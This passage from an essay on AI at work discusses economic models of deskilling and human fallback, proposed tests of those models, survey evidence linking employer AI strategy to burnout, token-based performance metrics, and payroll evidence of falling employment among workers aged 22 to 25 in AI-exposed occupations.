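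Aouad and colleagues also consider AI that produces better work when it succeeds but fails just as often. People may respond by putting in less effort, so they get worse results when it fails. Under some conditions, this loss exceeds the gain from the better AI, even if nobody's skill has changed. Caosun and Aral's model doesn't include this effect because its AI never fails outright.

Finally, Caosun and Aral track only one skill, although they accept that a programmer who delegates routine code might get better at designing systems. According to the MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), some employers have tried using AI to help novices learn a new field faster. With a = 1, a new skill that added 2% to Owen's output would make up for the long-run loss. But it might not help him find another job if other employers still wanted the old skill.

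### Workers as a fallback for AI

A company may need its workers' old skills when its software can't do the job. UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes accountants who had relied for years on rule-based software to track the value of fixed assets. Their company didn't discover that they had lost the skill until a client found errors in reports they had prepared by hand. The company had to pay the software provider to fix the errors.

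*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, June 2026) models this problem with AI that improves and workers who can change employers. In each of two periods, the AI either works or fails, and if it fails, the worker does the task alone. The company decides how much to involve the worker when the AI works. Involving workers who are less able than the AI lowers output now but builds their skill for later.

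Suppose AI gets 80% of overruns right, Ruth 75% and a new analyst 40%. If neither person can leave, the company gives more hands-on work to the new analyst, who has more to learn than Ruth. The company needs only an adequate fallback, not two experts.

If Ruth and the new analyst can both leave the company, it may give the hands-on work to Ruth instead. Singh and colleagues assume that the market sets pay, so companies compete for staff by offering jobs that build skill. Involving Ruth reduces output only slightly, because she is nearly as good as the AI, and a little extra skill raises her future pay more than it would raise the new analyst's.

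The model separates two kinds of AI progress: better results when AI works, and fewer failures. Fewer failures make a fallback less necessary but also give workers less practice. To keep their skill, workers have to be involved in at least this share of the work:

e/(e + fp)

Here e is the rate at which skill erodes, f is the rate at which people learn, and p is the probability that AI fails. With e = 0.3 and f = 0.5, values that Singh and colleagues use in their charts, the share is 60% if AI fails 40% of the time and 86% if it fails 10% of the time.

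In Caosun and Aral's model, increasing *a* always leads to more AI use and less skill. In Singh and colleagues' model, better results from AI lead a company to involve workers more if they can leave, but have no effect if they can't. Fewer failures reduce the involvement of workers who can't leave, but can raise or lower the involvement of those who can. Competition for staff might therefore protect some skilled workers from the trap, but it could leave novices with less practice.

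Competition can also discourage companies from building skill, because workers take it with them when they change employers. In one example, a company that involves its workers fully earns 7.465 per worker, while an identical competitor that doesn't involve them at all earns 7.732, because it later benefits from the skill that the other company built. But the AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the result is weak evidence about companies with reliable AI.

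Singh and colleagues assume that everyone knows when AI has failed. That assumption fits a self-driving car that stops and calls for help better than it fits a report that gives the wrong cause. In their model, people learn most from AI that fails fairly often, because they get practice taking over. In the Tuck researchers' model, AI that is right most of the time is the most dangerous kind, because people stop checking it. Owen's situation is closer to the Tuck model, since he gets no signal when a report is wrong.

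### Observations that would refute the models

Caosun and Aral compared their model with five existing experiments. Weaker workers gained most in three of them and stronger workers in the other two, and a measure of how much judgment an occupation needs separated the two groups. With only five studies, a random score would produce the same split one time in ten. The comparison also doesn't test whether skill falls over time.

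To test that, they suggest randomly varying how much people use AI, or how they use it, and measuring every six months how well they perform without it. If people who handed most of their work to AI kept as much skill as those who handed over little, the model's central assumption would be wrong.

Such a test would have to last for years. At a learning rate of 0.3, someone who hands over 37.5% of their work loses less than 3% of their skill in three months. The patent lawyers' trial was too short and too small to detect a loss of that size, so the seniors' good results don't refute the model.

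The colonoscopy results raise the opposite problem, because the learning rate in the example is too slow to explain them. Detection fell by about a fifth in three months, but at that rate even doctors who left everything to the AI would lose only 7% of their skill in that time. If detection is proportional to skill and the fall was real deskilling, skill changes at least three times as fast as in the example. Doctors who stopped using the AI should then regain half of the lost skill within about nine months, which a hospital could check.

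Caosun and Aral also suggest studying outages. If their model is right, people who rely on AI should do worse during an outage than they did before they had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this in customer support, which is some evidence that the model doesn't apply to assistants that only suggest replies.

A company could test the conflict over time horizons by randomly giving some managers bonuses for this quarter's output and others bonuses for results over several years. The model predicts that the first group's staff will use more AI and lose more skill, but only in jobs where the long-run gain from AI is small or negative. If the two groups' staff used equal amounts of AI in those jobs, short-sighted managers would not be a good explanation for the trap.

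Testing Singh and colleagues' model requires data on who does the hands-on work and who changes jobs. Researchers could study places that ban noncompete agreements. The model predicts that, after a ban, companies will shift hands-on work from their least skilled staff towards people who are nearly as good as the AI. If they don't, or if workers choose jobs without regard to what they will learn, the model's account of competition is wrong.

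Singh and colleagues also assume that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice, whereas Caosun and Aral assume that everyone loses skill by handing work over to AI. A company could test which assumption holds by giving its best analysts AI for tasks they still do better than the AI, then checking a year later whether they can do those tasks equally well without it.

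## What employers decide

Ruth could use the same AI tool at a new employer and find it more tiring, because companies differ in what they tell staff about AI and in what they reward. Employers also decide whether to keep hiring beginners, who need practice to become experts.

### Telling workers what AI is for

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of 33,743 US workers, repeated between 2023 and early 2026. Respondents reported how often they used AI and whether their organisation had communicated a clear plan for it. They also answered questions about burnout, job satisfaction and engagement, such as whether their opinions seem to count at work.

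The table compares frequent users, who use AI at least a few times a week, with people who use it once a year or less. Each column covers one kind of organisation, and the differences are in standard deviations.

| | No clear AI strategy | Clear AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −0.014 | +0.199 |
| Burnout | +0.115 | +0.041 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.054 | +0.090 |

Without a clear strategy from their employer, frequent users were more burned out than people who hardly used AI, and no more engaged. With a clear strategy, the burnout gap was about two-thirds smaller, but frequent users still reported slightly more burnout. Makridis's claim that a clear strategy tends to reverse both results is therefore too strong for burnout. The gaps are modest. If one standard deviation is about one step on the scale from "never" to "always" burned out, a gap of 0.115 standard deviations is equivalent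 to one in nine frequent users moving up a step.

Cheerful people may both use AI more and work for better-organised companies, so Makridis also compared the same people at different times. In this comparison, the extra engagement associated with a strategy shrank from 0.213 to 0.064 standard deviations but remained. The difference in burnout almost disappeared, so it probably came largely from which people worked at which companies.

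Makridis then looked at people who changed employers. Gallup doesn't record employers' names, so he inferred a change when someone's reported time in their job fell by more than a year between surveys. Among these people, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with burnout 0.272 standard deviations higher, and a clear strategy offset 0.234 of that. Job satisfaction followed the same pattern. These estimates come from fewer than 4,000 responses, and people choose their new employers. If Owen leaves a chaotic company for a calm one that also has an AI plan, his burnout may fall because the new company is calmer, rather than because of the plan.

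The plan may also be a sign of good management in general. Workers who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to say that their organisation had a clear AI strategy, even after Makridis accounted for their trust in its leaders. If workers judge the strategy by how their manager talks to them, publishing a document will do little. CIO Dive reports that more than half of workers in a survey by WalkMe, which sells software for introducing new technology at work, said senior leaders don't fully understand their company's AI strategy.

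Everything Makridis measured is self-reported, including the strategy. Comparing the same person's answers over time doesn't remove the effect of a good or bad month on all of them. Makridis, who works for Gallup as well as for universities, doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect. A company with many offices could get better evidence of it by having managers explain the purpose of AI in a randomly chosen half of the offices, then comparing resignations, sick days and ratings between the two halves.

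The surveys also offer limited evidence on augmentation and substitution. Among people who used AI at least occasionally, 42% of those with a clear strategy used it to automate basic tasks, compared with 33% of those without one. About 37% of users with high trust in leaders had AI help them learn new things, compared with 28% of low-trust users, while the two groups automated basic tasks equally often. A clear strategy may therefore encourage people to hand over work, and trust may encourage them to learn, though both differences could also depend on the kind of job.

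### Rewarding use itself

Some companies have rewarded people for using AI, regardless of what they produced with it. A Harvard Business Review article, quoted by beSpacific, describes firms that use token consumption as a proxy for performance. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. According to the article, Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers.

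Measures like these favour substitution. Suppose Owen has an agent write five versions of a report and discards four. He uses about five times as many tokens as he would for one version, and he has four more drafts to read. Ruth writes her own report and asks for one round of criticism. She uses few tokens, and a count of AI-written text would put her near zero. Her manager could conclude that she is behind even if her report is better.

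Several companies have since changed course. By June 2026, Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard that ranked staff by it, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026). ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) attributes the wider retreat to costs that rose without a similar rise in productivity. But a cap on tokens only limits spending, and an employer that wants better reports still has to decide what makes a report good. Behavioural psychologists in Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) similarly advise choosing the outcome before collecting the data.

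Pressure to use AI seems to be greatest on entry-level and early-career workers, who have the most left to learn. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, 45% of these workers reported such pressure. Their bosses may also experience the technology differently, since Makridis found that just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently in late 2025, about twice the share among employees who don't manage anyone.

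Workers under this pressure have a reason to exaggerate. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) describes employees who overstate how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. Pretending to understand AI may be getting less common. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of workers who admitted it in WalkMe's surveys fell from 45.2% to 28.3%. WalkMe's chief executive suspects that people have become more confident without becoming more skilled, but he has a commercial interest in that explanation because WalkMe sells a product to companies with that problem.

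Yet workers also have a reason to hide their use of AI. In experiments led by Samuel Meyers, a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but not judging the quality of the work. According to *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI* (Tangermann, 2026), supervisors trusted the employee 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time when the employee had. The gap appeared even where the workplace encouraged AI, so employees who follow company policy could still lose their manager's trust.

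### Companies that reorganised work around Claude

Workers may also hide the time they save. An executive interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) found that employees would not admit how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. The story appears in 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study.

The employees had some reason for their silence. Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly benefited employees and only 1% gave them more free time. Employers often don't say how they want employees to use the time AI saves. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), non-managers reported the least guidance on this, and more than half of them did not spend the saved time on more strategic work.

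Anthropic's economists conducted the 66 interviews at 58 US companies. All were customers, so companies that tried Claude and gave up are missing. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the economists chose the companies for variety, from new AI firms to century-old manufacturers, and stress that the sample is not representative. The interviews were anonymous, which should have made people more candid, but they were still talking to the company that sells them the tool.

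According to the interviewees, the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, quotes one approach of moving people towards tasks that AI can't yet do. This applies Autor's argument as management policy and has the same weakness. If AI becomes able to do those tasks too, the company has to reorganise again, and staff may have spent a year learning skills it no longer needs from them.

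Reorganisation can also add to strain. Some supervisors used AI-generated reports on workload and errors to ask staff why they had slowed down. This could easily reduce the sense of control that protects people from exhaustion. Colleagues of the heaviest users complained of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that took seconds to send but much longer to understand.

Neely (2026) writes in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that only two companies reported someone losing a job because AI had eliminated the position, while two-thirds said they were hiring less. Most of the reduction came from companies growing without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company used an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned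 to hire by more than 90%.

Existing staff at these companies are therefore safer than the word "automation" might suggest. But nobody can observe how many people a company would have hired without AI. A manager who planned to hire twenty reviewers and hired one can attribute the whole difference to AI, even if the plan was unrealistic. These companies' gains may also be unusual. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes much less success at other companies, some of which cut jobs anyway.

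### Employment of workers aged 22 to 25

When a company hires less, people without a job lose the most, and many of them are young. One company in Anthropic's interviews decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could get answers from its databases themselves, with AI writing the queries. Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries.

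The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used its records of 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do or help with, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

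Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. Companies hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, as Anthropic's interviewees also described, but young workers already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task from those where they mostly work with it. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of use.

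| Age | More substitution | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | No clear difference |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | No clear difference |
| 31–40 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 41–49 | No clear difference | +2.4 |

The pattern fits the idea that AI replaces what beginners know from textbooks and complements what older workers know from experience. The pattern also held for young workers when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used later versions of the Index. But the Index doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of use, as the edited email showed. The results also show only that augmentation isn't associated with the job losses that accompany substitution, not that it creates jobs for young workers.

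Base pay hardly changed in exposed occupations, although Autor and Thompson's model implies that it should fall for juniors when AI takes over the expert part of their job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that opposing effects on pay may have cancelled each other out, or that pay adjusts slowly. They lack data on bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs.

### How much of the fall AI explains

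Other researchers attribute much of the fall to different causes, and several of their objections are serious. The next table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth, depending on what Brynjolfsson and colleagues held constant.

| Held constant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
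| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (could be chance) |

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but they explain almost none of the gap. Remote work explains a little of it here, though Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much more. Beginners may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so employers of remote staff could have reason to prefer experienced people, with or without AI.

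Education is the most important factor and the hardest to interpret. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would reduce hiring in graduate occupations regardless of AI. Or AI may be replacing the knowledge that graduates gain at university, in which case holding education constant hides part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without controlling for education as a range.

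The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI, because Frank and co-authors found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, young workers in exposed occupations were doing about 13 points better early in the pandemic than in 2018 and 2019, and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss could be a return to normal, but the other 17 took them well below their earlier level.

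The greatest doubt is how far the results apply outside ADP's payroll data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. In a national survey by the US Census Bureau, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, which is consistent with zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The survey doesn't yet cover the period since 2024, when AI improved most, so newer figures should help settle this.

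The firms in ADP's data are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, and AI is probably one of the reasons. A rise in interest rates or a shift to remote work would not obviously affect young people most in occupations where workers hand tasks to AI. How much AI contributed is much less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal.

A company can employ a smaller share of juniors but more of them in total, as Anthropic may have done. From early 2025 to 2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report. But the company also tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff also tripled, it would now have twice as many juniors. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software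 managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) notes that outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's employment report, which came shortly before an expected stock market listing.

### Training the juniors who remain

Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical knowledge. People usually develop judgment on the job, so employers that require it when hiring make it harder for beginners to acquire.

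Suppose a company hires ten graduates a year, and three of them become senior analysts after eight years. If it cuts its intake to three, it saves seven salaries at once but will produce only about one senior analyst a year from the ninth year on. A manager who expects to leave before then has little reason to worry. The company could hire seniors from its competitors, but this stops working if the competitors have also cut their intake.

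Some law firms in Anthropic's interviews have instead changed how they train juniors. AI now writes the first draft of some documents, and a junior and a senior lawyer review it together so that the junior can develop judgment. The senior can explain why a word is dangerous, which juniors in the patent experiment may not have seen. But juniors would still get little practice at drafting, and nobody seems to have tested whether the method works.

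A firm could test this by randomly assigning new lawyers to draft alone, review AI drafts alone, or review AI drafts with a senior. After a year, the firm would assess how well they all write and review documents without AI. It should also count the seniors' hours, because joint review could use up much of the time AI saved on drafting.
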